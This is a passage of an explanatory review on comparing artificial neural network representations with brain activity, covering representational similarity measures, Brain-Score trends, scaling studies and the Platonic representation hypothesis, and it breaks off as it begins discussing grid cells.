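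Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so RSA, like linear predictivity, does not depend on which unit does what. But RSA is stricter, because stretching a layer's activity in one direction changes its similarity matrix. Linear predictivity can still treat the stretched and original layers as identical, since a regression can compensate by shrinking the corresponding weights. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on pairs of layers from simple networks and found that RSA scores closely tracked how well one layer could reproduce the other by rotation and overall rescaling alone.

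Neither method identifies the feature responsible for a match. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of searching for a neural response to the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Likewise, a network layer that encodes ripeness would perfectly match a brain area that encodes colour on those apples, and researchers would discover the difference only by including some apples that are green when ripe.

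### Different hidden layers behind the same outputs

A similarity score between two systems' representations, whether high or low, may not show whether the systems do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) tests the link between representation and function in networks simple enough to analyse completely. These networks have one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so the hidden vector is h = W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

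As a small example, let W₁ and W₂ both be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The second network's readout is then Q⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

| Input | Hidden vector in the first network | Hidden vector in the second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

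The two networks give the same output for every input, but the cosine between the two hidden vectors is 0 in the first network and 0.71 in the second. Someone who looked only at the hidden layers would conclude that the first network represents the inputs as unrelated and the second represents them as fairly similar. Linear predictivity would not detect this difference, because multiplying by Q or Q⁻¹ converts one hidden layer into the other.

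Braun and colleagues studied a task in which a network learns where items belong in a branching hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which of the many correct sets of weights the network has, and task-specific if the training data fully determine the matrix. One way to get a task-specific representation is to choose a correct solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Another is to choose one that minimizes the squared hidden activity plus the squared readout weights. In the hierarchy task, the first method gives a matrix that mixes the hierarchy with whatever similarities the inputs already had. The second gives a matrix in which items are more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy.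 Both methods still allow any rotation of the hidden vectors, so the activations of individual units look arbitrary even though the matrix is fixed.

Whether solutions were task-agnostic or task-specific affected comparison scores more than what the networks computed. Braun and colleagues let pairs of networks move at random among correct solutions and calculated R² between their hidden layers along the way. Pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different ones. Task-agnostic layers carry information about the input that the task does not need, so they predicted other layers well, but task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic layers poorly. With RSA, scores that involved task-agnostic layers varied unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores between task-specific layers were stable, but the two kinds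 of task-specific solution have different matrices, so the two kinds did not match perfectly even when the function was the same.

The proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden layer, but nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 rectified linear hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activity for 1,024 images until, taken together, it formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned the same digit to every training image. Keeping the labels is a looser requirement than keeping the exact outputs, but they could also change the similarity matrix substantially without changing the outputs at all, by methods such as adding hidden units that feed into nothing, like the extra unit in the exclusive-or example.

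The same freedom may help to explain why, in several species and brain regions, neural responses to a familiar stimulus drift over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. As the representations in Braun and colleagues' networks changed, a decoder fitted to the starting representation soon failed, although the networks' outputs stayed the same. Drift in the brain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its computation has changed.

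### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

If almost any representation would work for a task, it is surprising that the representations in trained networks and brains ever resemble each other. Braun and colleagues suggest that noise may explain the resemblance, but only if it is of a particular kind.

We can see the difference in the two small networks above. Suppose every weight has an independent random error with variance s², and write the errors as matrices E₁ and E₂. Apart from a smaller term, which has the same expected size in both networks, the error in the output is

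W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x

Its expected squared size is s²(‖W₂‖²‖x‖² + 2‖W₁x‖²), where ‖W₂‖² is the sum of the squared readout weights. In the first network, this is 4s² for each input, or 8s² in total. In the second, it is 5s² for (1, 0) and 7s² for (0, 1), or 12s² in total. The second network does worse because it gets some of its answers by subtraction. For the input (0, 1), it calculates its first output as 1 − 1, and an error in either number changes the result.

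If the weights are exact and the noise is in the input, neither hidden layer has an advantage. The output error is W₂W₁ multiplied by the noise, and W₂W₁ is the same for both networks, so the expected error is also the same, 4s² in total.

Braun and colleagues proved that this holds in general for their linear networks. The solutions that best withstand noise in the weights are all task-specific. The solutions that best withstand noise in the inputs include task-agnostic ones, as do the solutions that perform best on new data. We therefore can't infer the hidden layer's representation from a good test score. In the digit networks, most of the changes that preserved the outputs also made the network more fragile when noise was added to the weights. Duplicating units did less damage than the other changes because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

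This would favour task-specific representations in brains, since the strength of a synapse fluctuates. Most artificial networks have no such noise after training, so something else would have to favour these representations, such as a training method that favours small weights. The digit network did develop a task-specific representation after starting from small weights. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a tendency, not a general principle, and say that further evidence is needed before assuming that similar representations and similar functions go together.

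### Features that take up little of the activity

A network can use two features equally even though far more of its activity represents one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The other 27 inputs were irrelevant. The networks learned to report both features with perfect accuracy on new examples.

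The 2024 experiments measured how strongly a layer represents a feature by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value and calculating the share of the layer's variance that this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments and their implications for neuroscience, puts the figures for the last hidden layer at over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. The smaller share did not mean that the hard feature mattered less. Pushing the layer's activity along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without affecting its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller push than reversing the answers about the easy feature.

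A simplified case shows what a ratio of ten to one does to RSA. Leave aside the rest of the variance, and let the hidden vector for each input be (√10 e, h), where e and h are the easy and hard features, each equal to 1 or −1. The similarity between inputs i and j is then

10 e_i e_j + h_i h_j

A network that computes only the easy feature might have the similarities e_i e_j, and one that computes only the hard feature might have h_i h_j. Over a large, balanced set of inputs, the network that solves both tasks perfectly has an RSA correlation of 10/√101, or 0.995, with the easy-only network and 1/√101, or 0.10, with the hard-only network. RSA therefore makes it look almost identical to a network that solves only the easy task.

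Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those of networks that computed only the hard one. Surprisingly, networks that had all learned the same hard feature did not have particularly similar representations. In some comparisons, their representations looked more like those of networks that computed only easy features than like each other.

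The number of ways to compute a hard feature can explain this last result, whereas the difference in variance cannot. Of the two exclusive-or networks described earlier, one merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) and the other merges (0, 0) with (1, 1). Both compute the same function, but correlating each network's distances between hidden vectors across all six pairs of inputs gives an RSA score of −0.89. Linear predictivity does little better, since a weighted sum of the first network's hidden units explains only a third of the variance in each of the second's, even when fitted to all four inputs. A more flexible predictor wouldn't help, because it cannot separate inputs that the first network has merged.

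Learning order also contributes, because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the activity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap between the two narrowed. It closed when they also counted every pattern of activity related to the four relevant inputs. Features present in only 10 percent of the training examples took up less of the activity than equally difficult features present in half.

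The bias does not always favour the easy feature. In one experiment, ResNets, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Small networks trained with a particular combination of methods slightly favoured the hard feature. So a feature's share of the activity is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it, and we can't correct for this by assuming that the weakly represented features are always the difficult ones.

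These results are a particular problem for noise ceilings based on agreement between people. Such a ceiling treats as noise any activity in one person's brain that we cannot predict from another's. But two people might compute the same thing in ways that do not match, like the two exclusive-or networks, and then part of this apparent noise is the computation itself. In one comparison in *Representation biases*, networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. If the hard-feature networks were people, the easy-feature networks would exceed the noise ceiling despite being unable to do any of the hard tasks. A ceiling based on repeated showings to the same person avoids this problem.

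Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show how far a representation can be from what a system computes. A toy version that works only for addition hides a digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the secrets 9 and 8, the digits 3 and 4 both become 2. Adding the encrypted digits gives 4. Subtracting the secrets, which total 17, gives −13, and adding 20 to get back to a single digit gives 7, the right answer for 3 + 4. Whoever did the addition saw only 2 + 2. Full schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. A researcher who recorded every intermediate value could fail to find any of the quantities involved, even though the system was calculating with them.

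The encryption example shows only that a system need not represent the quantities it uses in a form that an observer can read. Nobody suggests that brains encrypt their activity, and these encryption schemes are too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues think that the need to compute efficiently could push brains and networks towards simpler and more similar formats.

The researchers still consider representational analysis useful. The easy feature that dominated their networks was real and controlled some of the answers. The networks that looked alike under RSA did so because they shared part of their computation. Strongly represented features also influence later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' activity, with both features equally good at predicting the label. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

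These biases cast doubt on any claim to have found all of a system's features. Changing the measure does not solve the problem, since cosine similarity gave much the same results, and ignoring variance would give equal weight to the many directions of activity that are just noise. Interventions don't fully solve it either, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found by methods with the same bias. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known features can explain. In their networks, this would quickly have shown that the dominant feature could not explain half of the answers. The check is much harder to do for a brain, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

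### Low scores between similar systems

Superposition can also lower the score between systems that encode the same features, because they may pack those features into their units differently. Longon and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a measure that pairs units one to one. If one network has a separate unit for each feature and another has units that mix n features equally, even the best pairs of units correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the networks arranged their shared features differently.

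Regression is less vulnerable, because its weights can rearrange the features. But if the predicting network has squeezed many features into a few units, no weighted sum can fully separate them. Longon and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on two image classifiers and predicted human brain responses from the dictionary entries instead of the original units. Prediction scores rose by 13.9 percent for a ResNet and 3.5 percent for a vision transformer.

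Longon and colleagues take this as a sign that superposition had been hiding some of the similarity, which is plausible but not certain. As they acknowledge, the encoder, a small nonlinear network, may produce useful new combinations instead of recovering existing features. The autoencoders also did not always help. Between two ResNets, the one-to-one score for a middle layer fell, and using dictionary entries on both sides of a regression usually made the prediction worse, probably because the two autoencoders' errors added up.

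A different difficulty arises when the stimuli have a symmetry. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most to its preferred direction, less to directions further away, and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the position of the whole set is arbitrary. If the units prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees each activate a different single unit, so their similarity is 0. If the whole set is turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units equally. The two stimuli then have one active unit in common, and their similarity rises to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

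The effect also appeared in networks that learned from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a single handwritten character. Different units covered different parts of the circle of rotations, but each network started from a different arbitrary position. The further apart two networks' positions were, the lower their score on centered kernel alignment, a close relative of RSA (correlation −0.91). A network's position had no clear relation to how accurately it reproduced the images.

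How much this affects studies of real brains depends on the number of neurons and how selective they are. In the circle example, the similarity can vary by 0.5 with four units, about 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen, provided each unit responds to half the circle. If the units respond more narrowly, the variation can remain noticeable even in large populations. Training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one run, fifteen units ended up sharing four preferred directions. The argument applies only if all directions are equivalent in the task. If vertical and horizontal are special, as they might be in recognizing objects, the position of the set is no longer arbitrary and a difference in the similarity matrix may matter.

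### What a near-perfect match guarantees

Similar representations do imply something about function in one situation. Almudévar and Ortega proved that if two layers can each reproduce the other exactly, using some family of transformations such as linear ones, then on any task, readouts from that family can perform equally well with either layer. The reverse is not true, because two layers may be equally good for recognizing dogs even if only one of them keeps information about the background.

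One study joined the early layers of one trained image classifier to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, using 58 classifiers in all. As the similarity between the two joined layers approached 1, the combined network became almost certain to keep at least 95 percent of the original accuracy. Many combined networks also worked well when the similarity was low. All the comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none involved transformers or brains.

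This result is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding of high linear predictivity between networks that compute different functions, because the two papers mean different things by function. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a readout could get from a layer, whereas Braun and colleagues mean what the network outputs. For example, swapping the rows of the readout matrix in the first of the two small networks above reverses the network's answers to both inputs, but doesn't change its hidden layer or the information available there.

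The guarantee also requires the match to be nearly perfect and to hold in both directions, and comparisons with brains usually show neither. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the hard feature took up about 5 percent of the activity but determined half of the answers. A model that captures 75 percent of the predictable variation in a brain area could be missing many features of that size. That score is still evidence that the model and the area share much information about the images, especially if it holds up on new images chosen to separate features that normally occur together.

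Even then, the brain may not use the information that the model predicts, just as a network may not use the information a probe detects. Pohl and colleagues give the example of activity that spills over into an area that plays no part in judging ripeness. A network could still predict that area's responses very well. As with networks, testing whether the brain uses the information generally takes an intervention. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys judge which way a pattern of dots was moving. When they electrically stimulated neurons that responded most to one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often.

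## Do more accurate networks resemble the brain more closely?

For several years, more accurate networks did seem to resemble the brain more closely. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained deep networks to recognize objects, without using any brain data, and compared them with recordings from monkeys looking at pictures of objects. The recordings came from the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognize things. It runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. The researchers used linear predictivity to measure how well each network matched the recordings. The networks predicted IT better than earlier models that people had designed by hand, and networks that recognized objects more accurately tended to predict IT better.

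The order of the layers also seemed to match the brain. Layers near the output predicted IT best, and middle layers predicted V4 best. Later studies found that early layers predict V1, according to *STSBench*, a paper about a different visual pathway. But a network can predict these areas without this ordering. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen. When each visual area had its own branch of the network, the branches did not form a hierarchy.

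The 2014 result raised hopes because nobody had tried to make the networks resemble a brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that a network trained only to classify objects matched neural recordings better than one trained from scratch to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognize objects had shaped the visual system, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain as a by-product of their usual work. Part of the advantage may have come from the classifier's much larger training set, since labelled photographs are far more plentiful than neural recordings.

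Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, turned such comparisons into a public leaderboard. Anyone can submit a model, and the site tests it on data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments, including the recordings that Yamins and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the procedure for V4 and IT. The data are responses to 2,560 images, recorded from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. The score is linear predictivity, a correlation calculated over ten splits of the images and divided by its noise ceiling.

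Early Brain-Score results showed a correlation of 0.92 between a model's IT score and its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. But the Brain-Score team had already noticed that the relationship was weaker among the most accurate models, according to *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023).

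### The turn at 70 percent

Linsley and colleagues (2025) plotted models' IT scores on Brain-Score against their ImageNet accuracy. The scores rose until accuracy reached about 70 percent, where models explained roughly half of the variance in the neural responses, then fell as accuracy improved further.

The trend lines follow only the models with the best IT scores for their level of accuracy, which could exaggerate the turn. The model at the peak was a recurrent network from a Brain-Score workshop, introduced in a paper about improving neural predictivity. People who want a high brain score and people who want high accuracy may build different networks, so the best brain scores could cluster at moderate accuracy even if higher accuracy doesn't itself lower them.

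The second neural dataset makes this less likely to be the full explanation. For that analysis, Linsley and colleagues took hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library that covers a decade of progress in computer vision. All had been trained on ImageNet, and none was chosen for its brain score. The researchers measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet in which an image can have several correct labels. Other researchers had spent a year measuring how well people do on this version. By this standard, 111 networks performed as well as people and four did better.

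The recordings, from 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in the other, came from an experiment that Linsley and colleagues first used in 2023. Each monkey saw 14 photographs many times, with a different part of the photograph in the neurons' receptive fields each time. This gave a map of how strongly each part drove the neurons. The researchers divided the networks' activity into patches matching those parts and fitted it to the neurons' responses.

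Once again, neural prediction first improved with accuracy and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019. The pattern was similar among the 135 networks in the 2023 paper, where one with 74.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as another with 84.9 percent. Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by tasks such as filling in hidden regions, did no better than the rest. Neither did networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, small alterations to an image designed to cause errors.

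The second dataset also helps rule out unfamiliar test images as the only reason accurate networks did badly. Brain-Score's IT recordings used greyscale images, many of which showed an object pasted onto a background, whereas the 14-photograph experiment used high-resolution colour photographs much more like ImageNet's. But its neurons were in regions that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the results in ways that are hard to predict. Their main defence was that the same decline appeared in three Brain-Score datasets of neurons that respond to objects.

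In the 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that could explain the scores. Among the less accurate networks, those before the turning point, the ones with more training data predicted IT better. Among the more accurate networks, nothing they tested made a significant difference, including the number of layers, the number of weights, the type of architecture and the diversity of the training data. Any of these choices could still matter, since networks in a public library differ in many ways at once.

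### Which parts of a picture matter to people

One explanation for the decline is that accurate networks rely on parts of the image that primates mostly ignore. To test this, researchers needed to know which parts people find useful. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) describes ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognize objects by highlighting the most informative parts of a picture. The players covered about a quarter of ImageNet and mostly marked animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights. In a separate test, people classified objects quickly and more accurately from these regions than from parts of the image that were merely eye-catching.

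The researchers correlated these human importance maps, image by image, with attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, peaked with a ResNet trained to withstand adversarial changes, and dropped sharply in more accurate networks. That ResNet captured about half of the variance in the human maps. In one example, people recognized a hare almost entirely by its head, while a vision transformer relied on background features such as grass.

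This is suggestive, but the two kinds of map measure different things. A player highlights what seems useful in a game, while an attribution map estimates a network's sensitivity. Neither directly shows what IT neurons encode, so the mismatch may not be the reason for the poor neural predictions.

Harmonization, a training method from the same group, tests this more directly by making networks rely on the parts that people highlighted. It adds a term to the usual training error:

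L = L_class + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(a))⁺ − z(P_i(m))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

L_class is the classification error, a is the network's attribution map for an image, and m is the human map. P_i blurs a map to one of several levels of detail, z rescales it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign means negative values become 0. The last term discourages large weights θ_j. A network can reduce the total error by classifying well and by depending on the same regions as people. For images with no human map, training uses only the classification error.

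In 2023 Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, including older convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and newer designs with transformer layers. The harmonized networks predicted the neurons in both monkeys significantly better than the best of the 135 ordinary networks, without the usual trade-off between accuracy and neural prediction. Since these were existing architectures, the architecture does not seem to be the main obstacle. The responses predicted by a harmonized ResNet-50 depended mainly on faces, arms and heads, while backgrounds and edges were much more important in an ordinary ResNet-50.

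This is the best evidence that relying on different features contributes to the decline. But the test may have favoured harmonization, because the players had marked animal faces and the neurons came from regions selected for responding to faces. A stronger test would use neurons chosen for other reasons. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50 to 60 percent of the variance.

### Better matches from larger models and longer training

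Other researchers have found that brain scores keep rising. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, varying model size, training length and image type separately. Pretrained networks usually differ in size, data and training method at once, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them resemble a brain.

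They compared the models with fMRI scans from eight people, who had each seen 10,000 scenes, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people, who had seen 22,500 images. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but can follow changes over fractions of a second. The main measure was linear predictivity, reported as a correlation.

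Four of the models differed only in size:

| Version of DINOv3 | Weights and biases | Average correlation with fMRI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Every gain was statistically significant but small. Making the model about 50 times larger raised the correlation by 0.011, and most of that came from the first two increases in size. Scores continued to improve with size in areas far from V1, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, but in V1 and V2 only the smallest models benefited from getting bigger.

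Training made a larger difference. It roughly tripled the average correlation, which reached half of its final value about 2 percent of the way through training. The models matched early visual areas first and prefrontal areas much later. With training, early layers also came to best predict early MEG responses and late layers later ones, with a correlation of 0.96. Layer order matched distance from V1 much less closely, with a correlation of about 0.4.

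Raugel and colleagues also noticed that the areas the models matched last are the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood. They suggest that training might mimic some stages of human development. But the correlation is based on no more than 15 brain regions, and many properties of the cortex change together from the back of the brain to the front, so another of these properties could explain the correlation.

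To test the effect of image type, three models were trained on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on photographs did best, even in V1. Training on almost any kind of image therefore seems to make a network more brain-like, with more benefit from the kind of scenes that people see.

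These results show that a network can continue to become more brain-like as its size and training increase, but all eight models belong to one family, so the same may not hold for other designs. Size and training are also only indirectly related to the accuracy that Linsley and colleagues plotted.

### A controlled test with 600 networks

Gokce and Schrimpf used a much wider range of designs, and trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They used ResNets, vision transformers, a recurrent network and several other types, with as little as one image per category and as much as the whole of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of images of objects that matter to people. Then they fitted curves to show how Brain-Score results changed with C, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, divided by 10¹³:

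Neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)
Behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The neural score covers V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural score shows how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects resembles that of primates. For both, 1 is the highest possible score. Putting some values into the formulas gives:

| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
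| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural score levels off below 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps climbing towards 1. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range of sizes they tested, so the predicted perfect match in behaviour is quite speculative. But the neural plateau also appeared when they trained ResNets with a self-supervised method, which suggests it isn't just a result of training with labels.

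Very different architectures ended up with similar brain scores. Before training, ResNets and other fully convolutional networks already predicted brain activity fairly well, and vision transformers did much worse, but the gap mostly closed with enough data. A recurrent network also did well at first but lost its advantage with more data. A high brain score is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares a network's architecture, because a rather different network could score about as well.

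The training data mattered more. Extra images improved the scores more reliably than extra weights, and Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that most additional computing power should go into data. Networks trained on Places365, which contains only scenes, did worse than those trained on a similar number of general images, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, although both studies used some of the same IT recordings. Part of the difference may come from how they drew the trends. The type of curve Gokce and Schrimpf used can rise and level off but can't turn down, so it would show a gentle decline as a plateau. They also averaged across several brain areas and trained their own networks instead of using ones that other people had submitted. Still, they describe the plateau as consistent with the earlier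 reports, and neither study supports the hope that further gains in accuracy will produce a much better model of IT.

### Are networks becoming more like each other?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose, more ambitiously, that all good networks are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events that produced them correspond to the real things.

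Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two networks by comparing each image's nearest neighbours in both. For example, the three images closest to a photograph of a hare might show a rabbit, a squirrel and a fox in one network, and a rabbit, a fox and a field in the other. The networks share two of the three neighbours, so they score 0.67 for that photograph. The overall score is the average across all images. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a range of visual tasks were more similar to each other than those that performed poorly were.

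They then gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, and checked whether each picture had the same neighbours in the vision network as its caption had in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision networks. This is hard to explain by similar training data alone, since some of the models had seen only images and others only text.

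One reason they give is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that do more have less freedom to differ. Another is that a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. These arguments seem reasonable, but task demands alone are not enough to make networks converge. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, fixing the output for every input still left the hidden layer almost completely free, so something else, such as a bias toward small weights, must narrow the range of representations.

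Huh and colleagues cite earlier work on brains, including the 2014 result, but made no new comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the extra assumption needed to extend the hypothesis to brains, which is that brains share the representation that networks are approaching. If they do, whatever pushes networks towards that representation should also make the networks more brain-like.

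### How much of the convergence survives closer inspection?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores in two ways. First, when the number of images is limited, measures such as centered kernel alignment give a positive score even to two unrelated representations, and this score rises with the number of units in a layer. Second, many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by luck.

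Their correction starts by shuffling the images in one of the two networks, so that a picture of a hare might be paired with the caption for a bridge. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times and find a threshold τ that chance scores rarely exceed. If s is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

For example, an original score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, the correction has to use the best match from each shuffled set too.

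Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between centered kernel alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the alignment scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour measure barely changed, and its correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, the overlap expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, so there was little to correct.

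There is good evidence that better models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but little evidence that they increasingly agree about how far apart everything is. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the contrast is still hard to interpret. The two kinds of measure differ in whether they cover only nearby images or all of them, and also in whether they compare ranks or actual distances, so either difference could explain the contrast.

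Other critics accept that networks are becoming more alike but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the events behind the data are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. In Pohl and colleagues' apple example, a pattern of activity might stand for "ripe", for "red" or for "ripe or red", and we cannot tell which from similarity scores. Two networks might therefore agree because they have learned the same accidental correlation.

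### How there could be both a decline and a convergence

Suppose that accurate networks all learn that grass is a useful clue for recognizing hares. They might then represent pictures of hares as similar to pictures of fields, making the networks more like each other but less like a brain that groups hares with other animals. Convergence between networks would then be consistent with everything Linsley and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the ClickMe results make it plausible.

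Raugel and colleagues did find convergence with brains, so their results need a different explanation. The difference may come from which brain areas each study covered. The benefit of larger DINOv3 models was mostly in areas far from V1, including some well outside the ventral stream, whereas Linsley and colleagues looked only at IT. An fMRI voxel also pools the activity of many neurons. A network could get better at predicting pooled responses while getting worse at predicting individual neurons, for instance if it captured the general content of a scene but relied on the wrong details.

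Another possible explanation is the choice of models. DINOv3 models share a design and a training method. The TIMM networks came from many groups that used different methods, but all of them were trained last on ImageNet labels. This final training could itself reduce similarity to the brain. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, became less similar to language models after further training on ImageNet. If something similar happens with brains, specializing in ImageNet may have caused the decline, and DINOv3 would avoid it because its training doesn't use labels. But self-supervised networks, which also train without labels, did no better in the 2023 study and reached the same plateau in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments.

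The inflation that Gröger and colleagues identified is unlikely to explain the decline. Linsley and colleagues reported each network's best layer, which would tend to favour deeper networks, and many of the most accurate networks are deep. Correcting for this should make the decline steeper, if it changes anything. Larger DINOv3 models also have wider layers, which give their regressions more units to work with and could account for some of their small advantage. Testing on new images limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because a regression on a wider layer is still more flexible.

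Different measures of similarity to human behaviour can even show opposite trends. Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger networks confuse objects in an increasingly primate-like way, but in the ClickMe comparison, more accurate networks relied on parts of the image increasingly different from those people use. These findings are compatible because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. A person and a network might both mistake a hare for a rabbit, the person because of its head and the network because of the grass.

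Researchers have tested some of these explanations better than others. The decline persists with natural photographs, so unfamiliar test images are probably not the cause. Harmonization shows that changing the features a network relies on can improve its predictions, at least for neurons in face regions. The effects of brain area, recording method and ImageNet training have not yet been separated. None of these studies ran the obvious test, which would be to run the DINOv3 models on the monkey recordings and the TIMM networks on the human scans, using the same measure for both.

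## If a network develops brain-like structures, does it work as the brain does?

A prediction score sums up the comparison between a network and a brain in one number. Sometimes a resemblance is much easier to see, because a network's units develop a response pattern that neuroscientists already know from neurons. The best-studied case involves grid cells, neurons that seem to help mammals keep track of where they are. Some networks trained to track position develop units that respond very much like grid cells, and researchers have argued since 2018 about what this means.

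### What grid cells do

In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described neurons in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds the hippocampus. Each neuron fired at many places as the animal moved around, and the places formed a lattice of equilateral triangles, so that every firing spot had six equally distant neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review twenty years of theories about these cells and list four facts that a theory should explain:

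- The lattice is hexagonal.
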